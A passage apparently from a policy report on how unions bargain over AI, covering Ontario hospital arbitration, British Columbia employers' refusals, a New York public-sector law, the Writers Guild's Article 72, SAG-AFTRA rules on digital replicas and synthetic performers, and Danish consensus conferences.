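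On August 17, the three-member board rejected the proposal, finding the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover changes related to AI. The hospitals therefore conceded nothing new on AI, and there is no sign that any of them altered a deployment because of the dispute.

The reasoning may still help the union. If a hospital introduces AI software without following the existing article, OPSEU could file a grievance, and the hospital would now find it hard to argue that the article doesn't apply. The main thing the union lost was earlier notice. A hospital comparing three products that read scans already anticipates using AI but hasn't changed anything yet, and by the time it does, it may have signed a contract with a vendor.

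The award also shows a weakness of interest arbitration for unions that want something new. An arbitrator can impose a term that the employer refuses, which American effects bargaining cannot do. But the hospitals could refuse the clause without facing a strike or postponing any AI project. OPSEU had to persuade the board that the current wording was inadequate, which is difficult before the wording has failed in an actual case. The contract expires on March 31, 2027, so the union can soon try again, and an example of a hospital that adopted AI without telling anyone would strengthen its case. According to its president, JP Hornick, OPSEU is bringing AI language to almost every bargaining table in the province.

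### British Columbia: "moving too fast" to negotiate

In British Columbia, some employers have refused to include AI in union contracts at all. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) quotes Crystal Braunwarth, co-chair of the provincial labor federation's AI committee, as saying that employers were "flat out refusing", arguing that nobody yet knows what AI is and that it is moving too fast. She said unions of longshore workers, health workers and teachers had all met this argument. The teachers' union had asked only for a committee to discuss AI, and it reports that the employer would not talk about even that.

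The faculty and staff association at the British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT), a public college, has 1,800 members and began bargaining in October 2025. It proposed adding AI to the contract's language on technological change, along with principles to prevent harm to employees; creating a joint committee; and requiring BCIT to disclose AI surveillance tools and have a person review any AI decision on hiring or discipline. Chris Hudson, the vice-president responsible for personnel, said publicly that the pace of change made it "impractical" to agree on contract language, and that BCIT already had an AI council of school leaders.

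The argument has some force against detailed terms but is much weaker against what BCIT's staff requested. A list of approved products could be out of date within months, and a contract that lasts several years is hard to correct. But a committee can discuss whatever tools exist when it meets, and a rule that a person must review a dismissal works equally well when the software changes. Fast change may even be a reason to have a committee, because the alternative is to wait for the next round of bargaining. Hudson thought the answer might be different in "three or four or five years".

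The contract for film workers in the province shows that an employer can agree on AI wording while the technology changes. Braunwarth also works for their union, IATSE Local 891, which represents about 10,000 theater and film workers. The contract defines terms such as machine learning and generative AI, requires employers to consult the union before they deploy an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Much of the language comes from contracts negotiated in 2023. Braunwarth, who has an interest in promoting her own union's contract, says the language "holds up" but needs revision.

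BCIT's staff lost even though the argument had not convinced them. Their chief negotiator, Colin Jones, said AI was not a top priority and the association chose not to hold up a settlement over it. The two sides ratified a contract in May 2026. BCIT could refuse with little consequence because it could keep using AI while the association waited for a contract.

### New York: a limit that unions do not have to win at the table

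A New York law that took effect on December 19, 2025 limits how public employers may use AI, according to *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by CSEA, a large union of public employees in the state. The law covers counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, community colleges and the state and city university systems. These employers may not use AI in a way that displaces employees, transfers their "existing duties" or takes away their rights under civil service law or a union contract. They must also disclose on their websites any tools that automate or replace human decisions about employment.

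A similar law has protected employees of state agencies and public authorities since July 2025. It also requires the state to keep an inventory of the AI systems in use. Kaiser's unions requested such an inventory but did not get one.

The statute protects employees, such as the staff at BCIT, whose employer would refuse an AI clause or whose union has other priorities, and it does not expire with a contract. If the union cannot waive this protection, it resembles what Calabresi and Melamed called an inalienable entitlement. The clerks' union could not then allow the agency to cut 30 jobs in return for generous severance, even if most of its members preferred that.

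The law leaves much for unions to negotiate. It does not set quotas, provide training or require a person to read a refusal letter. It requires disclosure of employment tools but does not limit how the scores may be used. It also does not require employers to bargain over buying a system, as New York's pending bill on notice before procurement would.

The law's effect depends heavily on how courts and agencies interpret it. If a county benefits office lays off 30 clerks eighteen months after it starts using AI, it may blame a budget cut, and someone would have to show that the software caused the layoffs. The office could probably also avoid the ban on displacement by leaving posts unfilled when clerks retire, just as employers could avoid the proposed causal test for bargaining. The ban on transferring "existing duties" could reach further. Drafting decisions is one of the clerks' existing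 duties, so on a literal reading the office could not let software write the drafts even if every clerk kept her job. That would make the law close to a ban on automating tasks. On a narrower reading, the office could automate a task as long as no employee lost her position or a substantial part of her work.

The protection might also make it harder for the clerks to win other terms, such as those on workload, monitoring and training. Most of the benefits agency's $200,000 a month in savings may come from a smaller payroll. If the law prevents layoffs, the agency might save only $50,000 a month at first, and a four-month delay would cost it $200,000 instead of $800,000. By the earlier calculation, the concession the union could expect for settling quickly would fall from $350,000 to $50,000.

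## Consent and pay for writers and for actors' digital replicas

Film and television unions have mostly let studios use AI, but have won rights over their members' writing, likenesses and voices. A studio may use software to draft a screenplay, but if it hires a writer to revise the draft, it must pay her as if she had started from scratch. It may also build a digital replica of an actor, but it needs the actor's consent for most uses. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won these terms in 2023 after long strikes against the studios, which bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Both unions added to the terms in 2026.

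### A screenplay that begins with an AI draft

Article 72 of the writers' contract, reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), sets rules for generative AI such as ChatGPT but not for the older software used for visual effects or data analysis. Under the contract, AI cannot be a "writer" because it is not a person, and nothing it writes is "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that writers produce.

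This definition affects pay because a writer who revises an existing script earns less than one who writes a new script, and may have to share the credit. Without a rule, a studio could quickly generate a poor draft with AI and hire a writer only to "rewrite" it. Under Article 72, a company that gives a writer unpublished AI material as the basis for her script must tell her that AI produced it. The material does not reduce her minimum pay or count as a source when the credits are decided. It also does not disqualify her from "separated rights", such as the right to publish a book version, which the writer of an original story can keep.

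The WGA (2023) memorandum of agreement gives an example, and WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) supplies the current fees. Suppose a studio generates a screenplay for a film that will cost at least $5 million and hires writer A to rewrite it. The minimum for a rewrite is $46,152. But because the AI draft does not count as assigned material, A must receive the $103,822 minimum for a screenplay plus a $23,077 supplement. Her total is $126,899, the same as for an original screenplay and $80,747 more than for a rewrite. On a cheaper film, the supplement is $11,542, according to the AMPTP (2026) wage tables, and A would get at least $61,990 instead of $30,273.

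If the studio then hires writer B to rewrite A's script, B gets the ordinary $46,152, and A's script counts when the credits are decided. The two writers cost the studio at least $173,051, the same as if A had started with a blank page. The AI draft can still save money if it makes B unnecessary. The rule does less for a writer who usually earns far more than the minimum, because she has to negotiate the rest of her fee herself.

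Article 72 only defines what counts as literary material and does not ban AI scripts, although the guild's summary says that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". If a studio filmed an AI script without hiring a writer, there would be nobody to pay or credit under these rules. The union would have to rely on the companies' promise not to publish or exploit AI material in order to evade the article. That promise more clearly covers a studio that publishes an AI story as an e-book and then hires a writer to "adapt" it. Studios also have their own reason to keep human writers because they worry about copyright, and the contract lets them reject any use of AI that could weaken it.

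A writer needs the company's consent to use generative AI in her writing, and the company may not require her to use it as a condition of employment. It may still require software that generates no script material, such as a plagiarism checker. The writer can therefore refuse generative AI, but only in her own writing. The company can still use AI for budgets, marketing or visual effects.

### Scripts as training data

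In 2023, the guild also demanded a ban on using its members' scripts to train AI but did not get one. Article 72 instead reserves each side's legal rights, so the guild can still argue in court that writers who kept certain rights in their scripts also control the use of those scripts in training.

The WGA (2026) memorandum, dated April 4, 2026, leaves the rules on pay, credit and disclosure unchanged and amends only the last paragraph of Article 72. That paragraph already entitled the guild to meet each company at least twice a year about its use of AI. A company must now also notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to an outside firm, for payment, to train a publicly available commercial AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any".

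This clause ranks as notice with a right to discussion in the order of entitlements set out earlier. The guild cannot stop the license, and no writer is guaranteed a share of the money. The clause does not require the company to give notice before it signs. It also would not apply if a studio trained its own model, licensed scripts to a sister company or gave them away. The guild may still learn what scripts are worth to AI developers, which would help it in the next negotiations, although confidentiality agreements could limit what it tells its members.

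The guild has also pursued the issue outside bargaining. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights* page, updated on November 13, 2026, the guild's western branch joined two briefs in October supporting the plaintiffs in *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*. A court ruling that such training infringes copyright could give rights holders the power to refuse that the guild failed to win from the studios, though the studios themselves hold the rights to many scripts.

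### What a studio may do with an actor's replica

The actors' contract distinguishes digital replicas by how they are made. An employment-based digital replica is one that a studio makes of an actor it has hired for a film, often by scanning her body and face. An independently created digital replica is one that the studio did not make itself, such as a copy that the actor had made earlier. Under the 2023 contract, an actor whose employment-based replica appeared in extra scenes of the same film was paid for the days she would have worked in person, while the fee for an independently created replica was negotiable. Synthetic performers have separate rules.

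The table compares the 2023 and 2026 rules, as described in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Residuals are payments for the reuse of a film or program.

| What the studio wants to do | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Build a replica from the film's own footage, without a scan | Not spelled out | Same protections as for a scanned replica |
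| Digitally alter a scene the actor performed | No new consent if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Same, but only a script she had by the last day she performed the scene counts |
| Use an independently created replica | Consent and benefit contributions, with a negotiable fee | Also a day performer's minimum pay, and residuals if a live performance would earn them |
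| Use a replica to dub her into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027 |

Suppose an actress works for two days as a shopkeeper in a film. During editing, the director wants her in a new scene, and the effects team can build a replica from existing footage. Under the 2023 wording, the studio might have argued that this was not an employment-based replica because she had never been scanned. The 2026 contract requires the studio to get her consent and pay her. The director also wants to change a line in a scene she did perform. The studio can no longer rewrite the script after she has gone home and call the change "scripted". But if filming began in 2026, the studio may still use a replica of her voice for the French version without asking her.

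Under the 2026 contract, the studio must also restrict access to the replica to people with a legitimate business need. If the studio sells the replica, it remains responsible for how the buyer treats the actor, unless the buyer accepts the contract's protections, including arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and may not unreasonably withhold approval.

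The 2026 contract also adds a rule that protects the actors' ability to strike. Studios cannot use a replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, studios could keep filming with the replicas of actors who had consented months earlier, so they would lose less from each week of a strike and have less reason to settle. Studios can apparently still make changes that need no consent, such as small alterations to finished scenes, so they could complete some films they had already shot.

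### Whether an actor can afford to refuse

Requiring an actor's consent does little to protect her if the studio can hire someone else. Suppose a scan of an actor is worth $500 to the studio, and she is worth $200 more than the next candidate, who charges the same fee and will agree to a scan. If she refuses before she is hired, the studio does better by choosing the other actor. If she refuses halfway through filming, when replacing her might require $40,000 of reshoots, the studio will drop the request. A star can refuse safely at either point, but an actor with a small part can do so only once the studio depends on her, which gives studios a reason to ask before filming starts.

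The AI terms that the Association of Talent Agents lists do not forbid a studio from passing over someone who refuses a scan, but they require it to have an "articulable business reason" for seeking one. A plan to insert an actor into a crowd scene would presumably qualify, while scanning everyone in case the copies proved useful might not. The studio does not have to volunteer its reason, and an actor who has just won a part may not want to seem difficult by asking for it, so the rule will work better if the union asks on behalf of the whole cast.

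Advance notice helps actors only a little, because it gives them time to call an agent but probably not to find another job. Under the 2025 advertising contracts, a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before she works on creating or using a replica, or less if it hires her within those 48 hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Minimum pay does more than consent to protect an actor who can't afford to refuse. When fees for independently created replicas were negotiable, an actor who badly needed money could accept a token amount, which would put pressure on others to match it. The minimum stops actors from undercutting each other. It also makes a replica less attractive to a studio that wanted it only because it was cheaper than a day's work.

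The writers' contract avoids part of the problem by barring companies from making AI use a condition of employment, so writers don't have to bargain over it alone. But a company could still quietly prefer writers who volunteer to use AI. Film writers often work from project to project, and a writer who isn't hired again may never learn why.

Writers face similar pressure when a company wants AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, because they are there to ask for work. The guild tells members to refuse, on the grounds that a transcript gives the company free written material. A writer who refuses may lose the assignment to one who agrees, but if nearly all writers refuse, the company gains nothing by looking for someone else. The guild's advice cannot guarantee that they will refuse, because each writer still has a reason to agree.

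It is unclear how often these pressures decide the outcome, because neither union appears to have published figures on how many members refuse a scan or an AI tool, or how many lose work for refusing.

### Breaches that are hard to detect

No arbitration award or proven breach under Article 72 or the actors' 2023 replica rules appears to be public. This could mean that studios obey the rules, that the unions settle complaints privately, or that violations go unnoticed. A writer who receives an AI outline under an executive's name may have no way of knowing that AI wrote it. The guild asks members to report AI material and requests to use AI, and it kept its legal right to demand information from companies to enforce Article 72.

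Arbitrators may eventually have to decide what the disclosure rule covers. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, says that employers must disclose AI-generated notes. But the clause itself covers material that a company instructs a writer to use as the basis for a script. A studio could argue that comments on a finished draft don't meet that definition.

### Two strikes, then agreements without one

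The writers' strike is unusually direct evidence of leverage because the studios' earlier position is on record. The WGA (2023) comparison of offers and results shows that on May 1, 2023, the AMPTP rejected the guild's AI proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss technological advances. After a 148-day strike, it accepted the rules on pay, credit, disclosure and compulsory AI use. The guild valued the whole contract at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' earlier offer and $429 million for its own proposals.

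The comparison probably overstates what the writers' strike achieved on AI, since the studios might have improved their first offer anyway. The actors' strike also added pressure. SAG-AFTRA issued its strike order on July 13, more than two months before the writers settled, and suspended it on November 9, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). The actors' strike lasted 118 days. The studios were therefore without both writers and actors for much of the summer, and nobody can tell how much either union would have won alone.

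In 2026, both unions reached agreements without a strike. The actors' talks ran from February 9 to March 15 and from April 27 to May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), and ended about two months before the new contract was due to begin. One explanation is that the 2023 strikes had made the threat of another believable. Theories of repeated bargaining suggest that an expensive dispute can help a party in the next negotiation. In a statement published by TheWrap, SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, said the deal "builds on the gains of 2023", though he was also urging members to ratify it.

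Another explanation is that the studios gave up little by agreeing to the new terms, though this fits some terms better than others. Having to have a business reason restricts a studio little when it can keep the reason to itself. The dubbing rule is a more substantial concession because it removes a freedom the studios had under the 2023 contract. If it was the studios who insisted on a later starting date for the rule, that suggests they valued this freedom. Minimum pay for independently created replicas also costs the studios money, though how much depends on how often they use such replicas.

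The studios conceded much less on training. The actors' contract has a notice clause almost identical to the writers', with the same right to a meeting and no power to refuse a license. This was probably as far as the studios would go for either union without a strike.

Another priority for the writers was their health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had contracted and fewer of them had work. The WGA (2026) summary of the deal calls the fund "a key focus" and puts the companies' new contributions at $280 million over the contract. Members also accepted higher premiums and deductibles to make the fund solvent. A union that needs this much from an employer has less bargaining power left for AI, and writers who are short of work are less able to sustain a strike over it.

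The advertising contracts suggest that other employers may accept similar terms once a strike has established them. The 2025 deal included notice and consent terms for digital replicas, and DLA Piper describes it as SAG-AFTRA's first major agreement without a strike since 2022. Advertisers could see what the studios had already accepted and what had happened when they resisted. But the deal doesn't show whether advertisers feared a strike or found the terms affordable, since an advertiser that wants a well-known performer usually has to negotiate with that performer anyway.

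## Synthetic performers and the duty to notify, justify and bargain

A right of consent does not protect actors from synthetic performers, because these AI-generated characters resemble no real person whose consent a studio could seek. The loss falls on an actor who might have got the part, and usually no one can tell who that would have been. SAG-AFTRA has therefore negotiated a right for the union rather than for individual actors. A studio may decide alone to use a synthetic performer, but it must notify the union and bargain. This is effects bargaining written into a contract, so the union can enforce it through arbitration.

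### The 2023 clause

The first version appears in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023). It defines a synthetic performer as a digital character that is meant to look like a human actor, and does, but does not look like any identifiable one. The definition also requires that no human voices the character, that it is not a digital replica, and that the studio has hired nobody to play the role. If a studio uses such a character in a human role that a union actor would have played, it must give the union notice and a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any".

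The words "if any" meant that honest bargaining could end with no payment. The clause set no deadline for the notice and did not require the studio to explain why it wanted a synthetic performer. It was also narrower than ordinary effects bargaining. The benefits clerks' union could negotiate over retraining, discipline and workload, but payment was the only subject the actors' union could insist on discussing.

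The definition leaves several ways around the duty. If a studio hires a voice actor to speak for an AI-generated face, the character no longer counts as a synthetic performer, even though an on-screen actor still loses the part. A producer could also argue that an AI character replaced no one because the production would have cut the scene rather than pay an actor. Aliens and other non-human characters are exempt because studios have long created them digitally.

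The clause has a separate rule for a studio that names a real actor and one of her facial features in an AI prompt and gets a character with that recognizable feature, such as her eyes. The studio must then get her consent and bargain with her, but it owes the union no further discussion or payment. A studio that wanted to avoid the union could look for an actor who would accept little money for the use of her eyes.

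### What the 2026 contract added

The current contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. It keeps the duty to notify and bargain, and adds several commitments listed in the Association of Talent Agents' summary.

Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that human performers will continue to work under the contract. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* describes this as a promise to "overwhelmingly" use union performers. One synthetic performer in one film would hardly break such a promise, but an arbitrator could use the principle to interpret the contract's more specific terms.

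Producers "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. People involved told TheWrap that the two sides did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value". The union can argue that value to the film is different from savings for the studio, but a producer might answer that the savings paid for a better battle scene. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who drew wide attention in 2025, is a harder case. If audiences came to a film out of curiosity about her, she would bring a kind of value that no human actor could.

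The most demanding part of the clause requires the producer to show that the synthetic performer adds significant value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. Producers usually justify synthetic performers by pointing to scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, according to Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator. A replica can do those scenes too. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the two technologies can do nearly the same things, and that the main difference is that a replica is based on a union performer who must consent and be paid. If that is right, a synthetic performer's main advantages are often that it is cheaper and requires no performer's consent, and neither obviously counts as value to the film. A producer could still justify using one in a story about an artificial character, which the producer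 might want AI to portray.

Producers commit to "a strict notice and bargaining schedule", though the summary doesn't give the number of days. Missing a deadline is now a violation in itself, whereas under the 2023 clause the union could only argue that late notice had deprived it of a real chance to bargain.

If a producer breaks any of these commitments, the union may ask an arbitrator for damages "not necessarily" limited to what a human actor would have earned.

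### Whether failure to agree is enough for arbitration

Accounts of the contract differ on when the union can go to arbitration. TheWrap reported in May, and again in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, that the union can if it and the producer do not agree. That would make arbitration the normal last step of every failed negotiation, much as it is for Ontario's hospital workers.

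The contract language suggests a narrower right. The signed 2023 text allows arbitration of "claims for violation" of the clause and limits the remedy to money. The 2026 summary likewise lets the union arbitrate "should Producer violate any of the foregoing". TheWrap quotes the summary's damages provision but paraphrases this condition. Under the summary's wording, the union must show a breach, not just a failure to agree.

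In many disputes this will make little difference. If talks fail because the union thinks a synthetic performer adds nothing that a replica could not, the union can claim that the producer broke its commitment on additional value. A producer might object that "do not intend" only describes plans, like Governor Shapiro's letter to Pennsylvania's employees. That objection looks weak, because the summary lists the statement among the commitments a producer can violate and requires the producer to demonstrate the additional value.

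The difference matters when the two sides disagree only about money. A producer might prove that its synthetic performer adds significant value, meet every deadline, bargain honestly and offer $2,000 when the union wants $20,000. The producer would then have met all its obligations, so the arbitrator would have no claim to decide. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an article by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, describes the clause as a "bargaining process", which fits this reading.

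### One proposed use, from notice to ruling

A hypothetical studio is making a film about a mountain rescue. In one sequence, a climber speaks a few lines, then falls into a crevasse. An actor would cost $20,000 in pay and benefit contributions, and getting the actor and a safety crew onto the glacier would cost another $15,000. An AI-generated climber and voice would cost $5,000.

The studio first has to decide whether the clause applies. It does, because the climber is a human role, the character looks real but doesn't resemble any actual person, and nobody has been hired to play or voice it. The studio then notifies the union by the date the schedule requires.

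In the negotiations, the studio explains that the fall is too dangerous to film. The union asks why it can't hire an actor, film the dialogue in a safe place and use a digital replica for the fall. The studio might accept this. It might also offer to pay into the union's benefit plans, or hire an actor to voice the climber, in which case the climber would no longer count as a synthetic performer.

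If they do not agree, the union cannot stop the filming under the published terms. The studio can use the synthetic climber and wait for a claim. The arbitrator would decide whether the studio followed the schedule, bargained in good faith and showed that the synthetic climber was significantly better for the film than a replica. The studio would probably lose on the last point, since its only argument is danger. The award might be $20,000 or considerably more, but the climber would stay in the film.

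A studio that loses therefore pays a price that an outsider sets after the event, as under Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, but one that wins may owe nothing beyond what it offered in the talks.

### The "Tilly tax"

Before the deal, the union had considered a simpler rule, a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*). A producer would have paid into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland argued that "economic incentives" had to "drive work for humans".

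The studios refused the payment. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and studios have long been reluctant to set terms for technology that has no record of use. But a studio sure it would never use synthetic performers would lose nothing by agreeing to a tax on them. The refusal suggests that the studios wanted to be able to use synthetic performers later without paying much, or that they feared setting a precedent for other technologies.

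In the glacier example, the tax would be $20,000. The synthetic climber would then cost $25,000, compared with $35,000 for an actor, so the studio would still choose AI. A tax equal to an actor's wage removes the saving on wages but not on travel, safety crews and time. Cheaper AI would not weaken the tax, however, because the studio would owe the same amount even if the synthetic performer were free.

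Under the process that the union accepted, the studio's expected cost is $10,000, half of the tax, if the arbitrator awards only the actor's pay and the union has a 50% chance of winning. To deter the studio as strongly as the tax would have, awards would have to exceed the actor's pay and average $40,000, or more if the union might never learn about the synthetic climber.

The process also takes time. Crabtree-Ireland expects negotiation and possible arbitration to last about a month, which a producer would have to fit around shooting dates, locations and crew availability. If the glacier studio first considers using AI during filming, when a pause would cost $50,000, it will hire an actor. If it plans the sequence six months ahead, the month adds little expense beyond its lawyers' time. A studio can reduce its wait by giving notice early, as a Californian public employer can.

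The tax and the process would therefore discourage different uses. A tax grows with the role, so a studio would pay the most for a synthetic lead in a whole television series. A month of talks costs about the same for a lead as for a climber with three lines, but the studio would save much more on the lead, so the talks would deter it less. For large roles, the union has to rely on the threat of large damages.

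The tax would also have let any studio that paid it go ahead without explaining itself. Under the process, the union learns about each project in advance, hears the studio's reasons and can propose a replica or a human voice. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that this would allow discussion "in real time on real projects" and prepare for more concrete terms in the next contract. But the tax would have brought in money from every use, whereas the process does so only when the union negotiates it or wins a case.

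### A price in advertising

Advertisers had already accepted a form of the tax. Their commercials contract with SAG-AFTRA (2025) forbids producers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". A producer that breaks this rule must pay the union's benefit plans what a human would have earned. The rule depends on motive, like the labor-cost test that courts developed from the Fibreboard case, and it has the same weakness, because an advertiser can nearly always name a creative reason.

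The contract also requires a payment that does not depend on proof of motive. DLA Piper's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) explains that a producer must pay within 30 days of the first broadcast if it puts a synthetic performer in a commercial with at least one human in a principal on-camera role. The producer owes one and a half times the session fee, which is the minimum for a day's performance, plus benefit contributions. DLA Piper's account carries some weight because one of the firm's partners was the advertisers' chief negotiator.

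How close this comes to a full Tilly tax depends on an ambiguous sentence in the contract. Actors in commercials earn much of their money from use and holding fees, which advertisers pay to broadcast a commercial and to keep it available. The sentence could mean that the producer pays those fees in full for a synthetic performer, or only that it pays benefit contributions calculated on them. With a session fee of $800, use and holding fees of $10,000 and the 19.95% contribution rate for advertisers in the bargaining group, a human would cost about $13,000. A synthetic performer would cost about $13,400 if the producer owes the fees in full, but about $3,400 if it owes only the contributions on them.

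If a commercial has only synthetic performers, the fixed price no longer applies, and the producer and the union must negotiate in good faith over a contribution, "if any". An advertiser that replaces its last human performer might therefore pay less than one that keeps her.

| | Film and TV, 2023 | Film and TV, 2026 | Commercials, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union's role before use | Notice and bargaining, with no set schedule | Notice and bargaining on a fixed schedule | Bargaining only if the commercial has no human performers |
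| Justification | None | Significant additional value, even over a replica | Saving money on performers must not be a main or material reason |
| Payment | Negotiable, possibly zero | Negotiable, possibly zero | Fixed if a human has a principal on-camera role; negotiable if all performers are synthetic |
| Training AI on members' performances | Meetings about payment | Notice and a meeting when a studio licenses them for a fee | Only with the union's consent |

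Advertisers conceded far more on training than the studios did. They may not train generative AI on work that actors do under the contract, or let anyone else do so, unless the union agrees. This gives the union a veto over one use of AI, which an advertiser can't get around by paying an individual actor to consent.

A fixed payment is useful only if someone knows it is due, and a good synthetic performer is hard to recognize. A 2026 California law that the union supported requires advertisements shown in the state to disclose synthetic performers, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. This makes detection easier because the union can compare the disclosures with the payments its benefit plans receive.

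### Deterrence without a strike

RedShark News reports that the union's leaders expect the film clause to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. They see the test's vagueness as an advantage. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that companies are as uncertain about AI as actors are and that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent", because an arbitrator may disagree with a studio about what counts as additional value.

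Critics reply that the test is too vague to rely on and that actors cannot strike over it until 2030. The vagueness can work against either side. A cautious studio that expects to use one synthetic performer may decide the risk isn't worth it, but a studio that plans to use fifty can lose the first case, learn what the arbitrator objects to and design the other forty-nine accordingly. The union risks an early ruling that novelty or visual style is "significant additional value", which could influence every later dispute. The vagueness probably deters studios most before the first few rulings.

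The objection about strikes depends on the no-strike clause, a union's promise not to strike while its contract is in force. American unions usually make this promise in return for arbitration. Even without such a clause, courts generally infer the promise for disputes that the contract sends to binding arbitration. The 2026 terms that the Association of Talent Agents lists contain no exception for synthetic performers, so the critics are very probably right that the union can't lawfully strike over a violation of the synthetic-performer clause before July 2030. An arbitrator could not hear a dispute about price alone, so the promise that courts infer would not cover it, but a standard no-strike clause would.

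The length of the contract adds to the problem. These contracts usually last three years, but the studios proposed a fourth for stability, and the union agreed only after they had "made it worthwhile to members", according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The union in effect gave up a year of its ability to threaten a strike in exchange for pensions and pay. That may have been a good trade, but the definition of a synthetic performer and the undefined test now have to last until mid-2030, while the technology they govern improves every few months.

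### An untested clause and the Darth Vader charge

No notice, negotiation or arbitration over a synthetic performer under the 2026 contract appears to be public as of early December 2026. The clause has been in force for only five months, and studios would have reason to keep such talks private. It may also be that no studio has tried to use one. In May the studios' own sources called the use of synthetic performers hypothetical, so even if none have been used, that would not show that the clause deterred anyone. The union has continued to seek AI terms elsewhere. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reports that its members were due to vote on expanded protections in television animation.

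The closest public dispute is about Epic Games' video game *Fortnite*, which in May 2025 introduced a Darth Vader who talked with players in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice. According to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, Jones had signed a deal before his death that allowed such uses of his recordings. Because this was a licensed replica of a known actor's voice, the clause on synthetic performers would not have applied to it even in a film.

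The union still filed a charge with the NLRB on May 19 against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that employs *Fortnite*'s actors under a union contract. The charge alleged that Llama had changed working conditions without notice or an opportunity to bargain, according to AP's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over use of AI*. SAG-AFTRA said that it welcomed the right of members and their estates to control replicas, but that it also had to protect actors who had previously imitated Vader's voice in games. Jones's consent could not protect those actors because he had no authority to give away the work they lost. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) observes that the dispute was about the process, not the technology.

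The charge appears to have produced no public ruling or settlement. Two months after the union filed it, members ratified a new video game contract with detailed AI terms, according to FKKS's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The contract may have made a ruling less important to both sides. The charge does not seem to have deterred Epic, which in April 2026 introduced a feature, built on the Darth Vader technology, that lets people who design their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters that talk with players.

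## Participatory technology assessment and what becomes of its advice

SAG-AFTRA can insist on talks about synthetic performers because the studios have signed a contract with it. Most people affected by AI have no such contract. A welfare applicant, for example, cannot demand negotiations with the office whose software scores her application. Participatory technology assessment gives people like her, or citizens chosen by lot, a chance to study a technology and advise whoever decides about it. The adopter can usually reject the advice legally, so the advice has force only if the adopter has another reason to follow it.

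### How a Danish consensus conference works

The consensus conference, the best-known form of participatory technology assessment, was adapted from an American model. In 1977 the U.S. National Institutes of Health began convening panels of medical experts to settle disputed questions, starting with breast cancer screening. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in 1986 to advise it and encourage public debate, replaced the experts with lay citizens, according to *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998). Participedia reports that the Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, including one on electronic surveillance.

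A panel usually has 14 to 16 members, who have no special knowledge of the subject and no substantial tie to an interest group. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes random selection within groups, so that a panel has, for example, as many women as men. Guston notes that earlier European organizers had relied on people who answered advertisements. Either way, members are people willing to give up eight days over about three months.

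The panel spends two preparatory weekends reading an introduction to the subject, writing its questions and picking its experts from a list. The conference lasts four days. For two days the experts answer the panel's questions in public, and between sessions the panel withdraws to work out what it still doesn't understand. The members then write a report together and present it to decision makers in front of an audience. They aim for a text that all of them accept. Perko (2025) distinguishes this consensus from the result of a majority vote or a negotiation.

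The panel controls the questions, but a planning committee of six to eight professionals draws up the list of experts. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, shows why that list matters. For a 2003 conference on environmental economics in policymaking, the committee put critics of the field on the list, and they challenged the economists in front of the panel. The economists defended themselves poorly, which Blok attributes to their failure to reflect on the value judgments behind their methods. A panel that heard only economists might never have learned that the methods involved value judgments.

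No one, including the government, has to answer the panel's report. In some conferences the experts may reply, and the panel may then revise its text. The Board sent its reports to parliament and tried to arrange meetings with the relevant committees, but members seldom came, according to Heierbacher in *The Danish Board of Technology*.

### Other formats, and who sits on the panel

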